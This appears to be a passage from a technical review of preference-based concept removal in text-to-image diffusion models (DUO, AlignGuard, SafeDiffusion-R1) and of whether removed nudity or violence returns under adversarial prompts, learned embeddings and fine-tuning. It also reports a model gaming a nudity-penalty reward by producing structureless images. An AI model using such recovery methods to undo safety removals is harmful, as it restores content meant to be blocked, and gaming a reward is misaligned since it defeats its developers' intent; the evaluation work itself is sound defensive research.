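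$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}|x_t)}\right] = \frac{1}{2s_t^2}\Big(\lVert\mu_q - \mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert_2^2 - \lVert\mu_q - \mu_\theta\rVert_2^2\Big)$$

Here $\mu_q$ is the mean that a sampler would use if it knew the true image, and the other two are the means that the reference model and the new model use. All three are the same noised image minus a multiple of some noise, either true or predicted. Subtracting one mean from another removes the image and leaves the difference between the true noise and the prediction. So the log-ratio depends only on the familiar denoising error,

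$$e_\theta(x) = \lVert\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert_2^2$$

and on the same error for the reference model, $e_{\text{ref}}(x)$. A lower error means a higher likelihood, which is why a minus sign appears in front of $B$ in the final loss:

$$L = -\log\sigma\Big(-B\big[\big(e_\theta(x^+) - e_{\text{ref}}(x^+)\big) - \big(e_\theta(x^-) - e_{\text{ref}}(x^-)\big)\big]\Big)$$

The constant $B$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and any weight that depends on the step. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) writes these factors separately, while Park and colleagues use a single $\beta$. The first inner bracket measures how much worse the new model has become at denoising the safe image, and the second measures the same for the unsafe image. Training lowers the first and raises the second.

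In the DUO paper, Park and colleagues print a plus sign before the last reference term, where this formula has a minus. The derivation requires the minus, and it appears in the formulas of Wang and colleagues, Lei and colleagues, and *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which uses DUO's own notation. At the start of training the two copies agree, so the correct brackets are both zero and $u = 0$. With the plus sign, $u$ would start at $2B\,e_{\text{ref}}(x^-)$. For $B = 500$ and an error of 0.1, that is 100, which would make the gradient weight less than $10^{-43}$, too small for the model to learn anything. The plus is presumably a misprint that didn't reach the code.

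### What a small change in error does to the loss

Take $B = 500$ and read the errors as averages over the entries of the latent. Suppose that after some training the error on the safe image has fallen by 0.001 and the error on the unsafe image has risen by 0.003. Then

$$u = -500\,\big[(-0.001) - 0.003\big] = 2$$

The loss has dropped from $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$ to $-\log\sigma(2) = 0.127$, and the gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.12. If the gap between the two changes widens from 0.004 to 0.01, $u$ rises to 5 and the weight falls to 0.007. A very small change in error is therefore enough to weaken this pair's effect on training.

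How small depends on $B$. The table keeps the same two changes in error and varies the constant.

| $B$ | Argument $u$ | Loss | Gradient weight | Gap in error needed for $u = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.513 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| 250 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.008 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 0.004 |

A large $B$ penalises drift from the original model heavily, so the model satisfies the loss while still close to the original, whereas a small $B$ requires a much larger change to satisfy it.

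The push to widen the gap weakens but never stops, because $-\log\sigma(u)$ keeps falling as $u$ grows and never reaches zero. When the safe image wins every comparison, no finite gap minimises the loss. For language models, *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that the margin between preferred and rejected answers reached 465 after 3,000 steps of DPO on a set of mathematics problems. Under IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed margin, it ended at 0.4. Park and colleagues use the optimiser Adam, which scales its updates by the recent size of the gradients, so a gradient weight that is four times smaller doesn't make the updates four times smaller for long. The falling weight does reliably shift influence from pairs that the model has learned to pairs that it hasn't, and to any other term in the loss.

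*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a simplified loss that drops the sigmoid and minimises the gap in error directly, with a weight that depends only on the denoising step. The weight is therefore the same however well the model already ranks the pair.

The argument $u$ depends only on the gap between the changes in the two errors. It would also be 2 if the error on the safe image rose by 0.002 and the error on the unsafe image by 0.006. The loss would improve by the same amount, even though the model had become worse at denoising both images. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) describes this in ordinary preference training, where the margin kept widening while both errors rose. A falling loss during removal is therefore poor evidence that the model still draws the safe alternative well.

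Does early slackening make a removal easy to reverse? One can infer that it might. If the loss is nearly satisfied after a tiny change in denoising error, the weights may not have moved far from the original, and a later trainer might need only a few steps to move them back. The inference has two weak links. A small change in error can come from a large change in the weights, and it can have a large effect on the picture. Patel and colleagues give the conversion from noise error to error in the estimated clean image:

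$$\lVert x_0 - \hat{x}_0\rVert_2^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}\,\lVert\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert_2^2$$

A gap of 0.004 in noise error becomes a gap of 0.036 in image error at a heavily noised step with $\alpha_t = 0.1$, but only about 0.0004 at a lightly noised step with $\alpha_t = 0.9$. The sampler also applies dozens of slightly altered predictions in a row, and their effects can add up. Only an experiment that fine-tunes the model afterwards can show whether the content stays removed.

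### Why DUO gives every unsafe image a safe twin

The loss works with any pair of images, so DUO is distinctive mostly in how it chooses them. Park and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of specifying what the model should forget with a picture of a naked woman in a forest. If training only pushes the model away from that picture, nothing in the data identifies nudity as the content to remove, and the model may also lose some of its ability to draw women and forests.

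A second picture with the same woman and the same forest, but with clothes, resolves the ambiguity. The gradient shows why. For one pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta L = B\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta e_\theta(x^+) - \nabla_\theta e_\theta(x^-)\big]$$

The two gradients are similar where the two pictures agree and largely cancel there, so the update concentrates on where the pictures differ. The cancellation is only approximate, because the network's prediction at one spot depends on the rest of the image. It is closer if both images receive the same noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* uses shared noise to reduce random variation, whereas Lei and colleagues draw the noise separately for each image.

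Good twins are hard to get from prompts alone. When Park and colleagues generated a second image with the unsafe word swapped for a safe one, the background and the person often changed too, so the two images differed in more than the nudity. They instead used SDEdit, which edits an image by partly noising and then denoising it. The model first generates an unsafe image, and the developer adds a moderate amount of noise, which blurs detail but leaves the rough layout. The model then denoises the image while guidance steers it away from the unsafe word and, where possible, towards a safe one such as "dressed". The result has the same composition without the nudity.

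The noise level must be high enough to remove the unsafe content but low enough that the twin otherwise remains the same picture. Patel and colleagues, who build their pairs the same way, also choose a middle level. Anything SDEdit changes by accident, such as a face or the lighting, becomes part of what the model learns to avoid. DUO therefore defines nudity as whatever differs between two batches of synthetic images, which is more precise than a single word but depends on the quality of the edits.

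Park and colleagues found that just 64 pairs of images were enough training data. The model makes both images in each pair, so a developer doesn't have to collect real pornography or photographs of injuries.

Park and colleagues contrast this with SafeGen, a method from the same period that also trains on image pairs. SafeGen uses ordinary supervised training to teach the model to produce a blurred version of an unsafe image. They object that training on blurred images could make the model worse at generating sharp ones. Blurring also obscures the harmless parts of an image, so the model gets less information about what it should keep.

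### What DUO trains and what it protects

DUO trains a rank-32 LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.4 without changing the cross-attention layers. This approach resembles ESD-u and is the opposite of UCE, which edits only cross-attention. Park and colleagues want the removal to depend as little as possible on the prompt because they too object that word-based methods leave the visual concept in the network.

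The reference model should in theory stop the rest of the model from drifting. In early experiments, Park and colleagues found that it didn't do so well enough. A likely reason is that the loss compares the two models only on the paired images, so it contains no information about how the new model handles a bowl of fruit. They added a second term, which compares the two models' predictions for pure noise:

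$$L_{\text{prior}} = \lVert\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_T) - \epsilon_\theta(x_T)\rVert_2^2$$

The term applies only at the last noising step, $T$, because at lower noise levels the latent still contains parts of an image, and matching the two models' predictions there would preserve the unsafe features along with everything else. At $T$ the latent is pure noise and contains no image. The term keeps the first denoising prediction close to the original model's, and that prediction strongly influences the picture's overall composition.

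The complete loss is

$$L_{\text{DUO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(u)\big] + \lambda L_{\text{prior}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. (In the printed version, the second term ended up under the minus sign that belongs to the first. Taken literally, that would reward the new model for disagreeing with the old one.) As the gradient weight on the pairs falls, this second term has relatively more say in each update, so late in training DUO may spend more of its effort on preserving the model than on removing anything.

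Nudity needed only one LoRA. Violence was too varied for that, so Park and colleagues divided it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, trained a LoRA for each and merged the four. If $W_0$ is one of the original weight matrices, merging at full strength gives

$$W = W_0 + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_3A_3 + B_4A_4$$

Each of the four products was the right correction for the original model, not for one that already contains the other three, so they can reinforce or interfere with one another where they alter the same weights. Removal also depends heavily on the developer's list of categories. A form of violence that fits none of the four has no preference pairs, so it is removed only to the extent that it resembles something on the list.

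### How well DUO worked

Park and colleagues tested the resulting model with two kinds of adversarial prompt and with learned embeddings. For nudity, they used 95 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, which searches for text whose embedding resembles that of an unsafe prompt, and 200 from SneakyPrompt, which substitutes nonsense for words that a filter would catch. The learned embeddings came from Concept Inversion, which puts them in front of prompts from I2P.

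On nudity, DUO's defence success rate was about 90% against both the prompt attacks and learned embeddings. The result against learned embeddings is more impressive because Concept Inversion fits its vector to the model after the removal. The two prompt attacks used prompts that were prepared in advance and not tailored to DUO, and the SneakyPrompt set came from a search on the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. The word-based removals had been particularly weak against attacks like Concept Inversion.

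Part of DUO's success against learned embeddings consists of corrupted images that the detector classifies as safe. The loss may explain this, because it rewards a high error on unsafe images without specifying what the model should draw instead, and the safe twin provides guidance only near the training images. Wang and colleagues demonstrate the general effect in a toy experiment. They trained a small diffusion model on points of a circle in a 32-dimensional space, then used preference pairs to favour the right half. Diffusion-DPO moved the points to the right, but many of them left the circle altogether. An image model that leaves the set of natural images in the same way produces something that isn't a picture of anything. It is a reasonable guess that this happened to DUO's model under attack.

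The results for violence were weaker, even with four separate adapters. This fits the difficulty of defining violence. It is also a reason not to generalise from nudity, which most removal papers test first and which has an unusually consistent appearance.

Park and colleagues report no significant degradation on unrelated subjects compared with the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has an FID of 13.52. They also plot LPIPS against defence success, which is fairer than giving a single figure because it shows what is lost with each gain in safety.

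DUO was also tested on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model that replaces the U-Net with a transformer and passes text and image through the same attention layers. Because it has no separate cross-attention layers, a developer can't choose to leave them untrained. The loss doesn't depend on the U-Net design, since it needs only a prediction error and a frozen copy of the model for comparison.

### Outside tests and the role of β

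Two other teams got much worse results for DUO. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) concludes that DUO preserves the model well because it doesn't remove enough. In the paper's tests, DUO had a competitive FID of 15.2, but its score for removing nudity was only 56.2%, compared with 85.4% for RECE, and an adversarial attack succeeded 98.3% of the time.

Patel and colleagues tested DUO at several values of $\beta$ on SD-Turbo, a distilled model that needs only a few denoising steps. The average defence success was 88.81% at $\beta = 100$, 39.50% at 250 and 15.98% at 500. This is the pattern to expect from the table above, because when $\beta$ is large, the model satisfies the loss before it has changed much.

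SD-Turbo is a harder case than the model DUO was designed for, so these results don't refute the original ones. Patel and colleagues argue that the whole approach is poorly suited to few-step models like SD-Turbo. Diffusion-DPO uses noise error as a stand-in for likelihood, which works when the model's output relates to the clean image by the simple conversion given earlier. Some few-step models compute the clean image differently, so a change in noise error no longer corresponds to the same change in the image they produce. They also determine the image within a few steps, which leaves less room for small corrections to accumulate.

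The choice of $\beta$ may also explain some of the disagreement on ordinary models. As with ESD and its variants, a result for DUO is hard to interpret without knowing the setting used. Anyone who publishes a model also has an incentive to choose a high $\beta$, because it gives better pictures on everyday prompts, and users notice picture quality long before anyone measures how much unsafe content is left.

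### The test that is missing

Park and colleagues recommend using DUO before an open release, but they report no tests of fine-tuning the weights after the removal. Even their strongest attack, Concept Inversion, leaves the network unchanged. The 90% figure therefore measures how hard the removed content is to reach in a fixed model, not how many images or training steps of fine-tuning the removal would survive.

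DUO's design gives reasons both to expect and to doubt that its removal would survive fine-tuning. DUO changes layers that help draw the content, which should leave less for a later trainer to reconnect than an edit like UCE does. But it leaves the cross-attention unchanged, so unsafe words still send their old signals into the network. A later trainer would have to repair only the layers that respond to those signals. DUO changed each weight matrix in those layers by a low-rank update, learned from a few dozen pairs under a loss that penalises distance from the original model.

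## Which attacks have preference-based removals been tested against?

Developers have tested preference-based removals mostly against prompts, though the DUO paper also reports tests with learned embeddings. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that fine-tunes a model after a DPO-based removal, although another method's comparison table could include such a result.

### AlignGuard: 723 concepts in one adapter

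DUO targeted nudity and four kinds of violence. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of loss to 723 concepts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. The method first circulated as SafetyDPO, and some later papers call it Safe-DPO.

Its training data, CoProV2, is entirely model-generated. A language model writes captions for each unsafe concept, then rewrites each caption without the unsafe content. The image model to be made safe then generates an image for each version. This produced 23,690 pairs, with 15,690 used for training and the rest for testing.

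These pairs match less closely than DUO's because they come from reworded prompts, a method that Park and colleagues had tried and dropped. Liu and colleagues describe their rewording as a minimal change, but they ask the language model for a very positive sentence and allow it to have the opposite meaning. The safe version of a street fight might then be a street party, and training would push the model away from everything that distinguishes the fight from the party.

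The loss has two terms. Both prefer the safe image $x^S$ to the unsafe image $x^U$, but one uses the unsafe prompt $p^U$ and the other the safe prompt $p^S$:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(x^S, x^U \,|\, p^U) + L_{\text{DPO}}(x^S, x^U \,|\, p^S)$$

The first term teaches the model to produce the safe picture when given an unsafe prompt. On its own, this also teaches the model to ignore prompts, so the second term pairs the same picture with a prompt that describes it. Without the second term, the share of inappropriate images on the test prompts rose from 7% to 16%, and images matched harmless captions less well. The share was 21% when Liu and colleagues replaced the safe picture with a plain black one as the preferred image, in imitation of a chatbot's refusal.

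A single adapter for all seven categories worked poorly, so Liu and colleagues train a rank-4 LoRA for each category, which takes about two hours on one GPU. They combine the seven with a rule they call Co-Merge. They run 100 unsafe prompts through the model with each adapter in turn and record, for every neuron, which adapter responds most strongly to each prompt. The merged adapter takes each neuron's weights from the adapter that responded most strongly to the most prompts. If that is the violence adapter on 40 prompts and the sexual-content adapter on 35, the merged adapter uses the violence adapter's weights unchanged. Co-Merge avoids the interference that can arise when DUO adds its violence adapters together, but it discards what the other six adapters learned at that neuron.

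The merged adapter produced inappropriate images for 7% of the test prompts, compared with 14% when Liu and colleagues simply averaged the seven. The single adapter scored about 20%, going by its results in the separate categories. (The paper prints an average of 16%, but that is the adapter's lowest score in any category.)

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignGuard reduced inappropriate images from 51% to 7% on its own test prompts and from 36% to 11% on I2P, which it hadn't trained on. ESD-u reduced them to 22% and 25%, and UCE to 33% and 30%. AlignGuard's FID was 70.96, close to the original model's 69.77. The comparison is slightly uneven because Liu and colleagues gave ESD-u and UCE only the names of the seven categories. When given all 723 concepts, both methods badly damaged the model, and UCE's CLIP score fell to 3.06. This supports the claim that word-based methods work poorly on long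 lists. All the harm figures depend partly on Q16, the classifier that Alam and colleagues dropped as unreliable.

Liu and colleagues also tested AlignGuard against four attacks that change only the prompt, each by searching for innocent-looking wording. Between 7% and 12% of AlignGuard's images were inappropriate, compared with 43% to 67% for the original model and 21% to 43% for ESD-u. Liu and colleagues don't state whether the searches ran against AlignGuard, which would be the harder test, or against the original model.

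For open releases, Liu and colleagues recommend merging the adapter into the weights and publishing only the merged weights, which they say makes the removal hard to reverse "without re-training". They didn't test the removal against retraining, which anyone with the weights can do.

### SafeDiffusion-R1: what an online reward adds and costs

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, which usually come from the original model. As training changes the model, the unsafe images it still produces may look less and less like those in the pairs. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) argue that removal should respond to what the model currently produces. Their method generates new images throughout training and scores each with a reward.

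The reward comes from HPSv2, a relative of CLIP that learned from people's preferences between images. It represents prompts and images as vectors of length one and normally rewards an image for pointing in the same direction as its prompt, which would encourage the model to obey unsafe requests. Kumar and colleagues therefore compute a safety direction $v$, which runs from the average vector of a few unsafe phrases to the average vector of a few safe ones. If a prompt's vector $z$ points away from $v$, they shift it before calculating the reward:

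$$z' = \frac{z + \alpha v}{\lVert z + \alpha v \rVert_2}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

In two dimensions, let $v = (1, 0)$ and let the second axis represent the rest of the scene. The shift moves an unsafe prompt from $(-0.6, 0.8)$ to about $(-0.12, 0.99)$. An image that matches the original prompt exactly then scores 0.87 instead of 1, while an image at $(0, 1)$, which keeps the scene but drops the unsafe part, scores 0.99 instead of 0.8. The image model still receives the original prompt, so it learns to respond to that prompt with the safer image.

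For each prompt the model draws a group of images, 16 in the main experiments. Training compares each reward $r_k$ with the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{s}$$

Images with a positive $A_k$ become more likely and the others less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps prompts with widely varying rewards, which tend to be the unsafe ones, from dominating training.

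This approach needs prompts but no image pairs. Kumar and colleagues also claim that it needs no learned reward model. They don't train one for safety, but they do use HPSv2, which is a learned reward model. A full run takes about 72 GPU-hours, compared with about 14 for AlignGuard's seven adapters on different hardware.

A model can also satisfy a reward in ways the developer didn't intend. When Kumar and colleagues simply penalised images for matching unsafe prompts, the model learned to produce structureless pictures that matched no prompt. The nudity detector found almost no nudity, but the FID rose from 90.91 to 167.49. The shifted reward avoids that collapse, but in a separate test on everyday captions it raised the FID from 37.35 to 52.28, a larger increase than ESD or UCE caused.

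Kumar and colleagues attribute the increase to training on synthetic images. They point instead to GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the right objects, colours and positions. Their model's GenEval score rose from 42.08% to 47.83%, but they had trained it on more than 7,100 prompts in GenEval's style. When they trained it on nudity prompts alone, it scored 44.12%.

The safety results in the paper's abstract come from two different models. On I2P, one model's images contained 15 detected body parts, but 33.43% of its images across all seven categories were inappropriate. The other model had 31 detections, and 18.07% of its images were inappropriate. AlignGuard's share in the same comparison was 19.82%, with two of the seven categories missing, so there is little evidence yet that an online reward removes more than fixed pairs do.

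Both approaches treat safety as a matter of degree. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that some content must never appear, which is a stricter requirement than giving it a low reward or rank.

Kumar and colleagues tested their model on I2P and on about 2,200 nudity prompts of their own. They also ran it with nine sampling schedules, and unsafe content fell to nearly zero with each. This is a sensible check for open weights because the user chooses the schedule. They report no tests with adversarial prompts, learned embeddings or later fine-tuning.

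### Safety guidance on top of DUO

A developer might supplement an incomplete removal with guidance that steers each image away from a list of unwanted words during generation. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tried this on DUO in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They rebuilt DUO from its public code at four values of $\beta$ and added two kinds of guidance. SLD subtracts what the unwanted words contribute to the noise prediction, and SAFREE moves the prompt's word vectors away from those of the unwanted words.

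On nudity, guidance often helped little and sometimes weakened the defence. At $\beta = 500$, adding SAFREE reduced DUO's defence success from 92.6% to 84.2%. Shin and colleagues explain that DUO has already taught the model to ignore the unwanted words, so what those words add to the prediction no longer points towards nudity, and subtracting it doesn't steer the prediction away from nudity.

They propose replacing the words with an embedding learned from harmful images, which takes about 15 minutes for each DUO model on a consumer GPU. Attackers use the same technique to recover removed content, but here the sampler steers away from the embedding. The table shows defence success on 95 adversarial nudity prompts with SLD. The number in brackets is one minus the LPIPS distance from the original model's images, so a higher number means a smaller change.

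| $\beta$ | DUO alone | DUO with unwanted words | DUO with learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 89.7% (0.54) | 94.7% (0.54) | 100% (0.42) |
| 500 | 92.6% (0.70) | 93.7% (0.68) | 97.9% (0.56) |
| 1,000 | 71.6% (0.77) | 71.6% (0.74) | 98.9% (0.63) |
| 2,000 | 44.2% (0.80) | 48.4% (0.78) | 93.7% (0.71) |

The embedding more than doubles the defence success at $\beta = 2{,}000$, but it also changes the images more. Plain DUO at $\beta = 500$ gives almost the same results on both measures. The case for the embedding is stronger at $\beta = 1{,}000$, where it defends better and changes the images less than plain DUO at $\beta = 250$.

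On violence, adding text-based guidance (SLD) to DUO at $\beta = 2{,}000$ raised defence success from 18.7% to 58.0%. DUO without SLD did slightly better at $\beta = 1{,}000$, reaching 61.3% with about the same change to the images.

None of this protects an open-weight model, since the user can leave the guidance out. The more relevant finding is that an embedding from one DUO model also worked as guidance for the other three and made the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate a harmful image. Shin and colleagues conclude that DUO models still share part of their representation of harmful content with the original.

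### What each method has faced

In the table below, adversarial prompts and learned embeddings belong to the same level of challenge but have separate columns because a removal can resist one and fail against the other. "Not reported" means that the method's developers give no result and, for DUO, that Shin and colleagues give none either. A team may have run a test without publishing it.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts | Learned embeddings | Benign fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
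|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | tested | tested | tested | not reported | not reported |
| DUO with embedding guidance | tested | tested | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| AlignGuard | tested | tested | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | tested | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Two broader studies of fine-tuning didn't test preference-based removals. Alam and colleagues tested eleven other removal methods by fine-tuning on harmless data. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covered only UCE and ReFACT, a method that edits the text encoder. These results can't replace a test of DPO, especially since the methods in Alam and colleagues' study differed widely under identical fine-tuning.

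### Untested arguments about durability

The main reason to expect a preference-based removal to last is that it trains against pictures, so reconnecting an unsafe word to its old meaning might not undo it. AlignGuard offers some indirect support for this. Its hate adapter, which was not trained on sexual content, reduced inappropriate images in that category from 54% to 11%, while the adapter trained on sexual content reduced them only to 16%. This suggests that the adapters change visual features that several categories share, although they may simply make every picture more wholesome.

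The embeddings that Shin and colleagues found count against this argument, because they suggest that DUO retains some of the original mapping from text to harmful images. AlignGuard's training could also leave some of this mapping in place. Its first loss term always pairs the unsafe image with an unsafe prompt, so part of what the model learns could be to recognise unsafe wording.

The main reason to expect less durability is that these methods deliberately keep the model close to the original, although two models can produce similar outputs without having similar weights. SafeDiffusion-R1 has a penalty similar to DPO's, and Kumar and colleagues report that their estimate of the KL divergence stayed below 0.05 throughout training.

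LoRA restricts the change further. SafeDiffusion-R1 uses it to train about 2.4 million parameters in a network of 860 million. In a weight matrix with 1,000 columns, a rank-4 update affects the output along only four independent directions of the input. A low rank could therefore make a removal easy to reverse deliberately, because there are few directions to correct. Benign fine-tuning might leave the removal mostly intact, unless harmless images depend on the same directions. Raising AlignGuard's rank from 4 to 16 reduced inappropriate images from 7% to 3% and worsened the FID from 70.96 to 77.67, but Liu and colleagues didn't examine whether the stronger removal also lasts longer.

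A first test of the argument about distance would take little work, because DUO's code is public and Alam and colleagues' general test uses only about 5,000 captioned everyday photographs. A researcher could fine-tune DUO models with different values of $\beta$ on the same harmless images and measure how much of the removed content they produce at several points during training. The models' starting levels would matter, because a model at $\beta = 2{,}000$ already produces nudity for more than half of the adversarial prompts before any fine-tuning, so it has less content left to return.

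## Does a removal survive fine-tuning on harmless images?

Removals often don't survive fine-tuning on harmless images. Three studies have tested this in text-to-image models, and each found that removed content came back in at least some of the models. They covered the word-based methods and those that select individual weights, but not preference-based removals.

### Seven methods and four kinds of content

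Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, removed content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods and then fine-tuned every model. The methods were ESD, UCE, MACE, SalUn, EraseDiff, SDD and Scissorhands. SDD trains a model to treat the unwanted word like an empty prompt, and Scissorhands finds the weights that most influence a concept and retrains them.

The removals covered 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, cars, ships, birds and unsafe content (hate, self-harm, violence and harassment, but not nudity).

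The fine-tuning images always came from the same domain as the removed content but didn't include it. After removing the 100 celebrities, for example, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained on 250 generated images of ten other celebrities. For unsafe content, they used I2P prompts that had produced no inappropriate image in ten attempts. In most runs they trained a LoRA for 1,000 steps, but they fully fine-tuned the UCE models.

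The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found the removed content, before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | Unsafe content | Celebrities | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 54.7 → 84.0 | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 |
| EraseDiff | 31.7 → 87.6 | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 |
| Scissorhands | 40.3 → 84.8 | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 |
| SalUn | 84.0 → 87.2 | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 |
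| SDD | not tested | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 35.5 |
| MACE | 27.5 → 31.9 | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 |
| UCE | 64.9 → 67.0 | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 |

(SDD has no result for unsafe content because the removal left the model unable to generate usable images of anything.)

The unsafe prompts were ones that I2P lists as producing an inappropriate image at least 70% of the time. The rates of 84% or more for ESD, EraseDiff and Scissorhands after fine-tuning are therefore about what one would expect from a model with no removal.

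UCE's unsafe rate barely changed, but UCE had removed little content that could return. Its rate started at 64.9%, just below the 70% that qualified a prompt for the test. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with golf balls, which still scored 80% after UCE was supposed to have removed them and before any later fine-tuning. The celebrity result is much better evidence for UCE, because the removal was almost complete and recognition rose only from 0.1% to 0.4%.

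MACE did best on unsafe content, where its small increase is within the variation between runs. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe a modest return of content with MACE on all four tasks, but the rate for objects fell, and the rate for celebrities rose from 4.2% to 39.1%, which is more than modest. Iron Man returned less often, appearing after fine-tuning in 10% to 37% of images for every removal method except UCE, which stayed at zero. That test used only five prompts, so a few images could change the result.

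Suriyakumar and colleagues repeated most of the tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with ESD, SDD and UCE. ESD removed unsafe content much more thoroughly from this model, but fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe content from 15.5% to 78.0%. With UCE, the rate again started high, at 65.2%, and rose to 71.5%. UCE's removal of celebrities held again, with a rate of 0.4% after fine-tuning, while ESD's celebrity rate rose from 29.1% to 92.9%.

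Alam and colleagues count this work among studies of deliberate attackers, but Suriyakumar and colleagues say they didn't choose the fine-tuning images adversarially. A film fan might well train a model on ten favourite actors without thinking of the other hundred, so the test is realistic for that user, but it doesn't show what happens when someone trains on landscapes. The celebrity images were also synthetic. If the original Stable Diffusion made them, training on them could have pulled the edited model back towards the original more strongly than training on photographs would have.

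### How little training is enough

Very little fine-tuning can bring removed content back. After MACE had removed ten celebrities, fine-tuning on 250 images for 20 steps raised recognition of them to 12%, and 50 images for 1,000 steps raised it to 16%. Using more images or more steps brought back more. Removing more concepts at once made the problem worse for ESD but had no clear effect on the other six methods.

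Suriyakumar and colleagues also varied which weights they trained after UCE had removed 5, 10 or 100 celebrities. LoRA restored none of the removed celebrities. Fine-tuning the full model or only the cross-attention layers left average recognition at 0.4% or lower. These low rates are surprising because UCE edits only the cross-attention layers, and training them further could have overwritten the edit.

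They also tested ESD on different sets of weights. Changing the cross-attention layers did the most to keep a celebrity or Iron Man from returning, and changing all the other layers as well helped only a little more. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports a similar pattern in its tests of revival attacks. Van Gogh's style returned after removal with ESD-u, which doesn't change the cross-attention layers, but not after removal with ESD-x, which changes only those layers. Golf balls removed with ESD-u returned after fine-tuning on just 50 images.

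These comparisons are evidence against the idea that a removal lasts longer if it avoids changing cross-attention, the layers that read the prompt. They also give reason to doubt that DUO's removals last, since DUO leaves those layers unchanged too, although its training on image pairs may behave differently. Changing cross-attention doesn't guarantee a lasting removal either. ESD changed it in its main celebrity test, and recognition still reached 95%.

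After fine-tuning, removed content sometimes appeared without being requested. For example, a model from which MACE had removed cars produced a car for the prompt "A photo of an airplane". Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for such cases in 2,000 prompts for other objects, counting only prompts that the model had got right before fine-tuning. The rate was highest for SDD, at 0.77%, followed by MACE at 0.40% and UCE at 0.37%. It was close to zero for ESD and zero for the other three methods. Some of these images could be classifier errors. But even a rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 images in a million, which would matter a great deal if the removed content were gore. Nobody has measured how often unsafe content returns in this way.

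### Eleven methods and everyday photographs

In SPQR, Alam and colleagues took more care to keep the fine-tuning data unrelated to the removal. They tested eleven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5: the ones above except SDD, plus RECE, AdvUnlearn, STEREO, Forget-Me-Not and SPM, which trains a very small adapter for each concept. The main fine-tuning data was about 5,000 captioned everyday photographs.

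The study used three fine-tuning profiles, which differ in both the weights they train and how long they train them. The lightest trains a LoRA for one to three passes over the data, the next trains only the cross-attention layers for three to eight passes, and the heaviest trains the entire U-Net for ten to twenty. If LoRA does less harm, that may be only because it ran for less time.

For the heaviest profile, Alam and colleagues also tried medical images, artistic images such as cartoons and stylised portraits, and captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi. They then used LLaVA-Guard and NudeNet to measure harm on the harmful prompts in ViSU and, in a separate comparison, on I2P and Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts.

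### A robustness score that doesn't match its formula

The paper converts the drift in harm, $\Delta_h$, into a robustness score:

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta_h}}$$

This formula can't have produced the published scores. If fine-tuning changes nothing, $\Delta_h$ is zero, so a perfectly stable removal would score $R = 0.5$. SalUn's published score under LoRA is 1.000, but the formula gives it at most 0.55, because its images were harmful only about 0.2% of the time before fine-tuning and the rate could fall by at most 0.2 percentage points. If harm is expressed as a fraction instead of a percentage, $R$ always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, which also rules out a score of 1.000.

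The supplement tests how much the overall ranking changes with the steepness of the curve, but it uses the same formula, so it doesn't resolve the problem.

Nearly all the scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fit a different rule, $R = e^{-\Delta_h/10}$, with harm in percentage points. Under this rule, a stable removal scores 1, and RECE's 0.980 corresponds to an increase of 0.2 points. The rule is reconstructed from the published numbers, and Alam and colleagues don't state it. Both formulas give a lower score for a larger increase in harm, so they would rank the methods in the same order. That ranking is probably sound, even though the scores can't be interpreted with confidence.

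RECE's overall SPQR score after general fine-tuning is also inconsistent, at 0.608 in the text and 0.956 in the table. The score is the harmonic mean of safety, prompt adherence, image quality and robustness, and the four components in the table do average to 0.956. A score of 0.608 would also put RECE below several methods that it supposedly beats, so the figure in the text is presumably an error.

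### Which removals lasted

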